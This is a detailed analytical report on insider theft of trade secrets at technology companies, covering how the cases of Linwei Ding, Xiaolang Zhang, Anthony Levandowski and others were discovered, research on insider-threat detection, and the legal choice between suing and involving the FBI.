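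| Samaneh Ghandali (accused) | Not public | By August 2023 | Not public | Live alert |
| Xiaolang Zhang | 28 April 2018 | From 30 April 2018 | Days | Review after resignation |
| Weibao Wang (accused) | August 2016 | After he left in April 2018 | More than 613 days | Review after resignation |
| Jizhong Chen (accused) | Not public | January 2019 | About six months at most | Colleague's tip |
| Anthony Levandowski | October 2015 | Around December 2016 | About 14 months | Misdirected email |

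Live alerts led to two of the seven discoveries, and Fuller closed the case in one of them. Logs were much more useful as evidence. They gave prosecutors dates and file names for Ding's uploads and showed what Zhang had downloaded, but in both cases a person had to become suspicious first.

Google might have found Ding's uploads without the tip. He had resigned, and a review of his last months, like Apple's review of Zhang, would probably have revealed them. But there is no sign that Google had begun such a review in the two days between his resignation and the tip, and it could easily have come too late to stop him leaving the country.

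Alerts probably work more often than court cases show. An employer that catches a transfer early can get the files deleted, take a signed statement and never tell the police. Google dealt with Ding this way on 8 December, and without the tip the public would probably never have learned about his 66 files. Nobody outside these companies knows how many similar cases ended the same way.

### What research says about detection

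The best public evidence on detection also comes from Google. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe a system that Google has used since 2018, so it was running throughout Ding's employment. They report that within weeks it uncovered several malicious events that nobody had suspected. They built and tested the system at Google and have published the model's code, but outsiders can't check the results because the access logs are confidential.

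Older systems mostly count actions, such as downloads per day, so they miss someone who takes a single valuable document. Facade scores each event, such as one person opening one document, by how unusual it is for that person. One neural network turns facts about the employee, such as role, team and meetings, into a vector, a list of numbers. Another does the same for the document, using the people who have opened it before. The score is the cosine distance between the two vectors, which is larger the more their directions differ.

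Google has too few known thefts to train such a system on, so the researchers generated artificial pairings of people and resources as examples of suspicious behaviour. They used a year of ordinary activity as examples of innocent behaviour.

To test Facade, researchers asked fifteen employees to act as thieves. The volunteers, mostly software engineers, used their own logins to look for secrets outside their normal work, including AI research and designs for a new hardware product. They took nothing out of the company. Investigators counted 980 events from this exercise, and the researchers mixed them with Google's real traffic of roughly ten billion events a year.

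The most conspicuous of the 980 ranked in the top three events per million. Finding events from three of the four groups of targets meant checking one event in 10,000, or thousands a day, which Kantchelian and colleagues consider too expensive. They had more success ranking people by their activity over the previous seven days. Analysts who checked the ten most suspicious people each day would have found three or four of the fifteen attackers.

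The paper puts the false-positive rate for finding attackers below 0.01 per cent, but checking only ten people a day in a company with more than 100,000 employees guarantees a rate that low, however badly the system chooses. The share of attackers found, between 20 and 27 per cent, is a better measure. With only fifteen attackers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 55 per cent, which is still far better than picking ten employees at random.

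The test also assumed that analysts would recognise an attacker whenever they checked one. Fuller checked Ding and did not.

Most of this is still more realistic than the data available to other researchers. Many studies use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, artificial logs whose creators generated normal behaviour by random sampling. Real employees are much less predictable, according to Kantchelian and colleagues, so a detector tested on these logs will probably produce more false alarms in a real company. Even on these easier logs, studies often report false-positive rates of around 1 per cent, a hundred times Facade's limit. Artificial logs may still help to show which of two detectors is better, but the error rates measured on them are a poor guide to what an employer should expect.

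Facade's test applies only partly to the engineers in these cases, because its volunteers searched for material outside their normal work. Zhang downloaded so much in one weekend that it would have stood out even in a simple count of downloads.

Ding's reading was harder to distinguish from his job because the documents he copied described the systems he worked on. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation is that it can't detect employees who misuse sensitive files directly relevant to their own work. Repetition also makes detection harder. When the researchers added copies of the attack events to the training data as if they were innocent, Facade could find some attacks with up to 16 copies, but with 256 it did worse than chance. Google relies on other defences against people who steal from their own projects, one of which was the data-loss prevention software that missed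 Ding's notes.

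## Departure as a warning sign

Software that flags unusual file access is less reliable at catching engineers who steal from their own projects, so employers also look for signs that someone is about to leave. Six signs recur in the cases of Linwei Ding, Xiaolang Zhang, Weibao Wang and Jizhong Chen: an outside job the employer doesn't know about, a long trip abroad, a visit to the office during leave, a burst of downloads, a sick parent given as the reason for going, and a flight already booked. None of the four men showed all six. Zhang came closest. Ding spread his main uploads over almost a year instead of taking files in a burst.

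No court has tried Wang or Chen, so their columns in the table contain allegations.

| | Ding | Zhang | Wang (accused) | Chen (accused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside work | Job offer by June 2022; own company by 30 May 2023 | Sought a job at Xpeng while at Apple | Accepted a job in November 2017 | Applied for two jobs |
| First known copying | 21 May 2022 | 28 April 2018 | August 2016 | Photographs from June 2018 |
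| Last known copying | 2 December 2023 | 30 April 2018 | About 18 April 2018 | By January 2019 |
| Exit | Resigned 26 December 2023; last day due 5 January 2024 | Resigned 30 April 2018 | Last day 16 April 2018 | Suspended 11 January 2019 |
| Flight | Booked 14 December for 7 January | 7 July 2018 | 27 June 2018 | January 2019 |

### Ding's outside work

Google employees sign an agreement not to do outside work that directly relates to Google's business. Ding's job included getting efficient performance from GPUs, the chips most companies use for AI. According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, emails from 13 June 2022 show that Rongshu, a young Beijing company developing software for the same purpose, had offered to make him its chief technology officer. The pay was 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares.

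During his five months in China from that October, Ding met investors for Rongshu. By 30 May 2023 he was running his own company, Zhisuan, and had applied for a place at the start-up incubator MiraclePlus. In November he signed an agreement giving up 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for investment. He did not tell Google about either company.

Ding's copying began 23 days before the first of those emails, so the offer cannot have prompted it unless he and Rongshu had already been talking. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, argued that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up. Fondo told jurors that Ding had "intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government, but they convicted him.

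The more obvious signs of departure came late. Ding assured Google's investigator that he had no intention of leaving, booked a one-way ticket six days later, and resigned twelve days after booking it. The flight was due to leave on 7 January, two days after his last day at work. Google's security staff collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January, and the FBI searched the home on 6 January.

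Ding resigned 238 days after his last main upload. A check of his final 30 or 60 days would have found the 66 files he uploaded on 2 December, which Google already knew about, but none of the uploads behind the charges. Finding the first upload would have meant going back 19 months.

### Zhang, Wang and Chen

Zhang's case is a typical example of a departing insider. He spent part of his paternity leave in China with his family. On the evening of Saturday 28 April 2018, the last day of the leave, he visited Apple's laboratories for less than an hour. The burst of downloads also appeared in a second database, where Proudfoot records 581 rows of activity that Saturday, compared with 610 in the whole previous month.

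When Zhang resigned on the Monday, he first cited his mother's illness and only later mentioned the job at Xpeng. Both reasons may have been true, and Proudfoot's affidavit gives no reason to doubt that she was ill. Zhang was still seeking a transfer within Apple before his leave, so he may have decided to go only shortly before he resigned. Xpeng said it had received no Apple information and had dismissed him, according to CNN's *Chinese engineer charged with stealing secret material from Apple* (2019).

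Wang allegedly kept his new job secret for much longer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets*, he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company in November 2017 and waited more than four months to tell Apple he was resigning. Prosecutors date all but one of the alleged thefts to the month he left, but he allegedly first copied the source code about 15 months before he accepted the job. A review of his last weeks could have exposed most of the alleged thefts but might not have shown when the alleged copying of the code began.

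Chen did not resign. Apple had hired him in June 2018 and warned him that December that his work had to improve. The warning fits his claim that the backup was insurance, but it cannot explain all of his photographs, because some dated back to June, according to AFP's *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019). According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Another Apple employee has been caught stealing trade secrets*, Apple suspended him without pay on 11 January, the day a colleague saw him taking pictures. In a case like Chen's, the employer is the first to know that the job is at risk and can check the logs before delivering the warning.

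The flights are weaker evidence than they look. Agents searched Wang's and Zhang's homes on 27 June 2018. Wang flew to China that night, and Zhang bought a last-minute return ticket for 7 July. Both flights came after the searches, so they could not have alerted Apple to copying in April. Employers also rarely see their staff's private bookings. A flight date is more useful to the FBI, which has to decide how quickly to make an arrest, but even then a ticket is limited evidence. Bloomberg Government reported that after the jury convicted Ding, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that he was not a flight risk and left him free until sentencing.

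### The 30-day finding

Much of the advice about departing employees goes back to CERT, a computer-security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2009) modelled 35 cases. The best-known figure comes from *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013), which found that more than half of the insiders in a later set of 48 cases stole at least some of the information within 30 days of leaving.

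The 30-day window has several definitions. Moore and colleagues count back from the end of employment. Dawn Cappelli, who worked on the earlier CERT study, counted back from the resignation in remarks published by Silicon UK, and advised employers to check the previous 30 days of email logs and removable-media records. The security company Cyderes counts 30 days on either side of leaving, or 60 in all. Ding's upload of 2 December came 24 days before he resigned and 34 days before his planned last day, so it falls inside Cappelli's window but outside Moore's.

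Moore and colleagues also estimated how far back an employer should look. Their database held 93 thefts of intellectual property, but only 26 had exact dates and the right order of events. For each of these, they measured the time from the last known theft to the day the insider left. They then fitted a geometric distribution, in which the last theft is slightly less likely to fall on each extra day before departure, and ran 1,000 simulations from it. In the simulations, reviewing the last three weeks would catch a little over 30 per cent of last thefts, and reviewing the last 60 days about 70 per cent. Extending the review beyond about 130 days added very little.

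These percentages are rough. The curve was the best of the five that the software tried, but it still fitted badly. If the curve were correct, a mismatch that large would occur less than 2 per cent of the time, and the paper acknowledges that it could be wrong. Even if the curve fitted perfectly, with only 26 cases the true figure for 60 days could be anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

The choice of cases matters more. Moore and colleagues used only US prosecutions in which the employer discovered the theft after the insider had left. Of the four engineers here, only Wang would qualify, because Apple caught Chen and Zhang, and Google caught Ding, before their employment formally ended. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because an employer that checks only the last few weeks will mostly find thefts from that period, and those are the cases that reach court and then the database.

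Measuring the time from the last theft to departure also makes a short review look more useful than it is. Ding's last upload was close to his departure, so a review of his final 60 days would have found it but missed every document he was convicted of stealing. Guangzhi Cao, the former Tesla engineer, made his final iCloud upload shortly before he left in January 2019, but he had been uploading since the previous March. A late theft is still a useful lead if the investigator then searches further back.

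Moore and colleagues recommend a short window because having people read the logs is expensive. That is a good reason to limit close reading, but an automatic search for transfers to personal accounts could cover an employee's whole time at the company for little more than the cost of keeping the logs.

### What a flag is worth

Infosecurity Magazine reported on a research review that found about 65 per cent of insiders who stole intellectual property had already accepted a job with a competitor or started their own company. The figure covers only thieves, so an employer can't judge the warning sign without also knowing how many honest leavers make the same moves. Most honest engineers who resign have also accepted another job, often with a competitor because their skills are useful there.

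A made-up example shows why. Suppose 10,000 people leave a company and 50 of them take secrets. The company has a rule, perhaps combining outside jobs with download counts, that flags 40 of the 50. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,950 honest leavers, or about 498 people. The share of thieves among everyone flagged is then:

40 ÷ (40 + 498) ≈ 7 per cent

This is quite a good rule, because someone it flags is about 15 times as likely to be a thief as the average leaver. But the company would have 12 honest people on its list for every thief. Catching all 50 thieves would raise the share of thieves on the list to only 9 per cent. Flagging 1 per cent of honest leavers instead of 5 per cent would raise it to 29 per cent, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger honest group.

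The share of flagged leavers who are guilty also depends on how many leavers steal, which nobody knows. If 500 stole instead of 50, the same rule would catch 400 thieves and wrongly flag 475 honest people, so almost half of those flagged would be guilty. A company that knows only about the thieves it caught cannot tell whether its own number is closer to 50 or 500.

A 7 per cent chance that a flagged person is a thief is enough to justify checking the logs. Suppose this second check also picks out 80 per cent of the thieves and wrongly picks out 5 per cent of the others. That would leave 32 thieves and about 25 honest people, so slightly more than half of those still flagged would be thieves. But these figures hold only if the errors in the two checks are unrelated. An engineer who downloads a lot of files to write handover notes could easily be flagged by both.

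Investigators should review the logs before interviewing a departing employee, and should start the interview with questions. Apple had its evidence ready when Zhang denied having been on campus. Without such a record, an interviewer must rely mostly on the person's manner, and an honest engineer may also be nervous or evasive about a new job.

Cutting access is easier to justify on weak evidence because it does little harm and the company can reverse it. The fairest way is to cut access for everyone in a sensitive job who gives notice, so that the cut doesn't imply guilt. The company loses some handover work, and Moore and colleagues designed their review partly to keep people productive until they leave. Cutting access also comes too late for files already copied, as it did with Zhang.

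An accusation needs much more evidence, such as a restricted file on a device or account that the company doesn't control. Moore and colleagues say their method is hard to test inside real companies partly because innocent insiders could be accused.

### Foreign travel and nationality

Foreign travel is a much worse signal than the rule in the example, because so many honest people travel. If 20 per cent of the honest leavers had recently gone abroad or booked a trip, flagging travellers would put 1,990 innocent people on the list. Even if all 50 thieves had travelled too, they would make up only about 2.5 per cent of it.

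Travel can suggest a motive when there is other evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Samaneh Ghandali photographed her husband's work screen about 24 times the night before the couple went to Iran in December 2023. If that is true, the timing suggests why she took the pictures, though the trip alone would have looked like any other family visit.

Nationality has the same base-rate problem, and it doesn't show what a person did or when. The review covered by Infosecurity Magazine found that about 25 per cent of insiders who stole intellectual property gave it to a foreign company or country, so a search for foreign connections would miss most of the rest. Anthony Levandowski's next employer, for example, was Uber, an American company. Suspicion based on ancestry also risks repeating the failed prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists.

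News reports can be unreliable even on basic facts. CNN called Chen a Chinese national, while NTD called him a US citizen. Apple's evidence against him did not depend on his citizenship.

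## Why companies call the FBI or sue

Apple reported its engineer Xiaolang Zhang to the FBI on suspicion of theft, and Google did the same with Linwei Ding. Waymo, Tesla, xAI and Intel sued when they suspected an engineer of theft. Congress gave companies a federal right to sue over stolen trade secrets in 2016, when it passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Before that, they relied mainly on state law.

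### What each route offers

| | Civil suit | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Restraining order within days; final result often takes a year or more | Search within days or weeks; sentence often takes years |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Search powers | The company's own logs; devices and testimony by court order, usually with notice | Search warrants without notice; grand jury subpoenas; arrest |
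| Control | The company chooses its claims and can settle | Prosecutors decide |
| Money | Damages or a settlement, if the defendant can pay | Restitution, if the court orders it; fines go to the government |
| Legal costs | The company pays | The government pays for the prosecution |
| Risk to the secret | Judge can seal filings, but the other side must learn what it is accused of taking | Judge can seal filings, but prosecutors must show the defence their evidence |
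| Defendant abroad | The company must deliver the court papers and find assets to seize | Agents can arrest a suspect before departure; afterwards they need extradition |

The FBI can act nearly as fast as a civil court, though civil suits are supposed to be the quicker route. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li on 28 August 2025 and got a restraining order five days later. FBI agents searched Ding's home nine days after the tip that exposed him.

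Criminal cases take longer to finish than civil suits. Searle (2012), in *The Criminalization of the Theft of Trade Secrets*, counts the right to a speedy trial as a saving for the victim company, but that right belongs to the defendant, who can agree to delays. Zhang's case took more than five and a half years.

Searle also argues that criminal cases return less money. In Economic Espionage Act cases from 1996 to 2008, courts ordered restitution from only 32 of the 147 defendants. This supports Searle's view better than the size of the orders does. The median order was $193,043, but a few very large orders raised the mean to $1.47 million, almost the same as the $1.5 million average damages an earlier study found in civil trade secret suits. The civil average also leaves out cases, however, since it covers only suits in which a court set damages.

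An engineer often can't pay a large judgment. Google won a $179 million arbitration award against Anthony Levandowski over how he had recruited colleagues to leave with him, and he filed for bankruptcy. Searle lists several advantages of prosecution, one of which is that prison punishes even someone with no money.

A company that calls the FBI gives up control, because it can drop its own suit but can't withdraw a prosecution. The judge can seal the secrets, but many of the embarrassing details come out in open court. Ding's trial made public the borrowed badge and the investigation that Google had closed too early. Searle adds that employees may resent seeing a colleague prosecuted.

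### Waymo, Uber and the judge's referral

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, about ten weeks after a supplier mistakenly sent it an email showing the Uber circuit board. It also sued Otto, the self-driving truck start-up that Levandowski had founded and Uber had bought, but it did not sue Levandowski. Uber had money and was building a competing car, and a civil court could order it to stop using Waymo's designs while the case was pending.

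The following month Levandowski invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself, although Uber needed his account of the 14,000 files to defend itself. On 11 May Judge William Alsup barred Levandowski from Uber's work on laser sensors and referred the matter to the US attorney, taking no position on whether charges were justified. Uber fired Levandowski at the end of the month for failing to cooperate with its own investigation.

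Prosecutors then helped Waymo, perhaps unintentionally. In November they told Alsup about a letter in which the lawyer for a former Uber security employee alleged that Uber had a unit for obtaining rivals' secrets. Uber had not given Waymo the letter, and Alsup postponed the trial so Waymo could investigate.

The trial opened on 5 February 2018, and the companies settled four days later. Uber gave Waymo 0.34 per cent of its shares, worth about $245 million at the valuation they used, and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its vehicles. A grand jury indicted Levandowski eighteen months later, in August 2019. He pleaded guilty, received a prison sentence and was ordered to pay about $757,000 in restitution, less than a three-hundredth of what Uber had paid. Most of the difference arises because the restitution order was against an individual, and prosecutors never charged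 Uber.

### Which cases prosecutors take

A company can ask for a prosecution but can't require one. The Justice Department's *Economic Espionage*, part of its manual for prosecutors, states that the Act is not meant to criminalise every theft for which a company could sue. Farella Braun + Martel's *3 Trends in Criminal Trade Secret Prosecution* quotes the five factors that prosecutors should consider:

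1. The scope of the crime, including any sign that a foreign government or its agents were involved.
2. How much economic harm the owner suffered.
3. The type of secret.
4. How effective a civil suit would be.
5. How far a prosecution would deter others.

The fourth factor seems to matter little in practice, though it ought to count against a company like Waymo, which had a rich opponent and good lawyers. Prosecutors charged Levandowski after the settlement. They also indicted Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, in 2022, two years after Motorola Solutions had beaten it at a civil trial over the same conduct. *When Trade Secret Litigation And Criminal Law Collide* (Notter, 2026) suggests that the civil case had arguably already remedied the harm.

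Notter, a lawyer at MoloLamken, thinks foreign involvement is the factor most likely to turn a civil dispute into a criminal case. But prosecutors also bring cases without it. Levandowski was prosecuted after he went to Uber, and Varun Gupta, a former Intel engineer accused of sharing secrets with Microsoft, was sentenced in Oregon in 2025.

Companies get conflicting advice about when to call law enforcement. Michigan State University's *What to Expect When Your Intellectual Property is Stolen* gives a prosecutor's view and urges victims to report the theft as soon as practical. Notter warns that in a low-value case between American companies, seeking a referral will probably do more harm than good. The prosecutor's advice fits a case like Ding's, where a ten-day delay might have let the suspect get away, but Notter's applies to the much larger number of disputes that prosecutors don't have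 time for.

### Li's right to silence

In the Li case, a lawsuit and an FBI investigation ran at the same time. Li worked on xAI's Grok model and accepted a job at OpenAI around the start of August 2025. xAI alleges that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. According to xAI's allegations, reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), Li hired a criminal defence lawyer and then confessed in meetings on 14 and 15 August and in a handwritten note. He let xAI examine his devices on 18 August, but xAI says he had changed the password to a critical account a week earlier.

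On 27 August FBI agents searched Li, his home, his car and his hotel room. They took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, according to his court filings as described in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. xAI sued the next day, which suggests that it had already spoken to the FBI. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Li of breach of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets, unlawful computer access and fraud.

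The Fifth Amendment limits what the government can force a person to say. It generally does not protect what someone tells an employer voluntarily, so a company can pass a confession on to prosecutors. Zhang's admissions to Apple ended up in an FBI affidavit this way.

A court order compels an answer. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and passwords and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. He had seven days to answer written questions under oath and ten to give testimony. All of this would also interest prosecutors. Even handing over a device can amount to an admission, because it may show that the person had it and knew what was on it.

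Judge Rita Lin barred Li from deleting files and from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information was gone. She saw no apparent Fifth Amendment problem with those orders because obeying them did not require him to say anything. A week later she ruled that he must attend questioning but could decide question by question whether to refuse to answer. She also let xAI start collecting evidence from other people and companies.

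If a defendant refuses to answer questions, a criminal jury is not allowed to hold the silence against them, but a civil court may infer that the answers would have been damaging, usually if other evidence supports that inference. The defendant can ask the judge to pause the civil case until the criminal one is over. The Constitution does not ordinarily require a pause, and judges weigh how far the two cases overlap against the harm of making the company wait. Defendants have a stronger argument for a pause after an indictment, which gives a company that wants a quick result some reason to sue early.

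California's professional rules bar lawyers from threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. xAI's lawyers could report Li or sue him, but could not threaten to report him to pressure him into settling.

By early December 2026, fifteen months after the search, no charge against Li had become public. That doesn't mean the FBI has cleared him. Samaneh Ghandali, for example, wasn't indicted until two and a half years after Google cut off her access. In October 2026, prosecutors arrested a former OpenAI engineer. They allege that he hid a recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

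### Suing the new employer

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired eight of its engineers and executives in quick succession as part of a scheme to get its secrets. This was a harder case to make than the one against Li, because xAI had to show what OpenAI had done and not only what its recruits had done before they arrived.

Beck Reed Riden points out that the restraining order against Li made xAI's case against OpenAI even harder to prove. OpenAI withdrew his job offer before he started work, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his files through him. The order was probably still worth having because, if xAI was right about what Li had taken, keeping the code away from a competitor mattered more than preserving a claim for damages.

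Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June she dismissed it for good, finding that xAI's allegations were speculative and at most described OpenAI passively receiving information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she worried a looser rule could make employers liable whenever they asked a candidate about past work.

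Outsiders can sometimes find evidence that a rival used stolen files. In 2019 WeRide, a self-driving company, won an early injunction against AllRide, a competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The court also noted that AllRide put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. Such clues are rare with AI models. The leading companies all release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement doesn't suggest theft.

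xAI gave notice of appeal in July 2026. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal costs, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. A company that sues in bad faith can have to pay the other side's lawyers, a risk it doesn't take when it makes a criminal referral. Such awards are rare, and most courts require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive. Losing twice is not enough to prove the second.

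### Tesla and Intel sue individuals

Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao in March 2019 over the Autopilot code he had uploaded to iCloud. It did not sue Xpeng, his new employer. Tesla and Cao settled in 2021, and no criminal charge against him has become public.

Cao's case is unusually similar to Zhang's, but Zhang was arrested and Cao reached a settlement with Tesla. Zhang had told Apple he was moving back to China, while Cao was taking a job with Xpeng's American operation, where Tesla could still sue him. That may fully explain the difference, but Tesla may also have contacted the FBI, and prosecutors may have decided that its lawsuit was enough.

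Intel sued Jinfeng Luo, a software engineer in Seattle, on 31 October 2025. Intel told him on 7 July that his job would end on 31 July, and it alleges that he downloaded about 18,000 files in the days before he left, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025). Security Boulevard dates his departure to 2025 and other reports date it to 2024, so Intel sued either three or fifteen months after he left.

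Luo asked the court to dismiss the case in March 2026, the latest public step in it. He says Intel didn't properly notify him of the suit and that he responded promptly once he found out (Lidgett, 2026, *Former Intel Engineer Fights Trade Secret Suit*). No criminal charge against Luo had become public by December 2026. A company has to deliver the papers to the defendant before a civil suit can proceed, and arguments over delivery can last months even when he is in the United States.

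### Explaining the choice

The technology's national-security value explains little on its own about whether a company calls the FBI or sues. Levandowski, Zhang and Cao all took self-driving files, but their employers responded differently. Prosecutors probably care about that value more than companies do.

A foreign recipient explains the choice better, though not in every case. Zhang and Ding both had work lined up in China, and both cases went to the FBI. But Cao also left for a Chinese company, and the FBI searched Li over files he was allegedly taking to an American company.

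Companies filed the largest suits because there was a solvent rival to sue. Apple, for example, went to the FBI about Zhang, but in July 2026 it sued OpenAI over trade secrets. OpenAI can pay damages and has to obey an American court. Money cannot explain Tesla's suit against Cao or Intel's against Luo. Those companies more likely wanted to get their files back and warn other employees.

The idea that companies call the FBI when a suspect is about to leave the country, and otherwise sue, fits these cases at least as well. Zhang, Ding and Jizhong Chen were all heading for China, while Levandowski, Cao, Li and Luo were all still in the United States when the suits began. A civil court can order someone to hand over a laptop but has little power over a person who has already left the country, whereas the FBI can make an arrest at the airport.

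The prospect of publicity could encourage or discourage a company from reporting a theft or suing. OpenAI accuses xAI of suing to generate bad press for a competitor, though a company in OpenAI's position would say this whether or not it was true. Most victims have reasons to avoid attention. Searle notes that investors may see a theft as a sign of poor security, which could lower the share price of a company that reports one.

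All these explanations rest on what companies did in public, and prosecutors rarely announce that they have turned down a referral. Tesla and Intel may have preferred to sue, or they may have sued because the Justice Department wasn't interested.

### Thefts that nobody reports

There is very little data on unreported thefts. Searle cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents said they would not report a theft to anyone outside the company. The survey appeared in a book published in 2005, before cloud storage was common, and it asked people what they would do rather than what they had done. It suggests that companies often don't report thefts, but it doesn't measure how often.

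Searle found 95 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008, or about eight a year nationwide. Hedieh Nasheri, whose book reported the survey, thought victims' failure to report was probably the main reason there were so few prosecutions. That is plausible, but prosecutors may also have rejected many referrals.

Some disputes stay hidden because companies pursue them in private arbitration. Google began its arbitration against Levandowski in October 2016, four months before Waymo sued Uber, and the public learned of it only through filings in the Waymo case. If Waymo had not sued, Google's claim could have remained private.

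## Proving that technical know-how is a trade secret

Prosecutors alleged 112 trade secrets in their case against Linwei Ding and failed to prove 97 of them, according to his lawyers' motion for a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026). The jury relied on the other 15 to convict him on all seven counts of stealing Google's trade secrets.

A confidential file doesn't necessarily contain a trade secret, even if an engineer broke company rules by keeping it. Prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the information meets every part of the legal definition, and they must also prove what the engineer knew and intended.

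### What the jury must find

A trade secret must be unknown to competitors and hard for them to work out by lawful means, such as reading patents or taking a product apart. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (Hamilton and Bumatay, 2026), a federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that, under federal law, the company claiming the secret must prove the second point. Three engineers had left Comet, which makes components for chip-making equipment, with thousands of confidential documents, and a jury had awarded Comet $40 million against their new employer, XP Power. The appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that XP had to prove the information was easy to find. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented because he thought Comet's evidence was strong enough to make the mistake harmless.

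Comet's case was civil, but criminal cases use the same definition of a trade secret. Prosecutors therefore have to prove that the information was not generally known or easy to obtain by proper means, and they have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than Comet had to meet. The most useful evidence is usually the time and money the owner needed to develop the information.

A trade secret's value can be "actual or potential", so an unreleased design can qualify. The amount of that value matters much more for sentencing than for guilt.

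Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. The Congressional Research Service cites a case about Goodyear's tyre-assembly machines, in which an appeals court said a jury could accept a fence, a security checkpoint and confidentiality agreements as reasonable. Requiring perfection would make little sense, because every theft shows that the owner's precautions failed.

Juries usually have to infer an engineer's knowledge and intent from what the engineer did, such as hiding the files or setting up a competing business, because engineers seldom write down that they mean to steal a secret and harm its owner.

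### The case against Ding

Each theft count against Ding covered one category of Google technology. Three concerned the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU): its internal specifications, the machines that house it and the software that manages it. Two covered the machines and software that connect thousands of GPUs, which Google buys from another company. The last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that takes data-transfer work off a server's main processor.

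According to the U.S. Department of Justice indictment, Google monitored its network, used cameras and guards, restricted some floors to certain staff and required employees to escort visitors. It also trained employees to protect trade secrets. Ding had signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and keep no copies after he left.

His lawyers argued that these measures were less impressive in practice. More than 160,000 people could open many of the documents, and some had no confidentiality notice. The defence said others were wrongly labelled, such as a cartoon marked "Confidential". "No one seemed to know what the system was," Grant Fondo told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government.

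The argument about access is the strongest of these, since 160,000 people hardly ever need to know the same secret. But everyone at Google had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the law doesn't limit how many insiders can know a trade secret. The verdict doesn't settle whether information this widely available can qualify, because the most widely available documents may have been among the 97 alleged secrets that prosecutors failed to prove.

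The defence also said that Google had already published much of the technology in patents. A patent ends the secrecy of whatever it discloses, but it need not disclose the detailed specifications that engineers work from. Similarly, Google Cloud customers could use TPUs without seeing the design documents.

The two sides called experts who seemed to disagree about the documents' value. Prosecutors said theirs had shown that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a defence expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had minimal value to competitors. Both experts could be right about replication, because documents that are insufficient to build a supercomputer can still save years of work. The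 law requires only that the documents have some value because they are secret.

Ding's other lawyer, Lora Krsulich, told jurors they were not there to decide whether he was a bad employee. "That is not a crime," she said, according to Bloomberg Government. She accused prosecutors and Google of turning the company's workplace rules into criminal law. She was right on the legal point, because confidentiality agreements cover far more than trade secrets, so breaking one doesn't prove theft. The jury accepted only 15 of the alleged secrets, although Ding had no right to keep any of the documents. That gives her argument some support, though it was not a defence to those 15.

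The jury deliberated for only three hours, Bloomberg Government reported. That is about a minute and a half for each alleged secret, though jurors had already heard the evidence over an 11-day trial. They may not have rejected all 97 of the secrets they did not find proved. In February Ding's lawyers wrote that the jury had found those secrets unproved, but in March they wrote only that it "did not find" them proved, according to MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026). Agreeing on one secret in a category was enough to convict on that count, so jurors may have left the other boxes blank.

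The total of 112 doesn't match the 105 documents that prosecutors spoke of. The difference is seven, which is also the number of categories, possibly because the verdict form also included a question about each category as a whole.

### The June 2026 order

On 29 June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial. He needed only to find that a reasonable jury could have convicted to uphold the verdicts, but he called the evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan overwhelming. According to MLex, he described Zhisuan as a company Ding "was in the process of forming" during the uploads.

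The indictment says Ding had founded Zhisuan by 30 May 2023, but the charged uploads ended on 17 April, so the company may not have existed while he was taking the files. The law doesn't require it to have existed then, because it was enough that Ding intended to benefit himself.

Fondo had stressed that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. This was relevant to Ding's intent, but theft does not require any of those acts. At a hearing in May, Chhabria said prosecutors could have charged each upload as a theft because each contained different information, Courthouse News reported.

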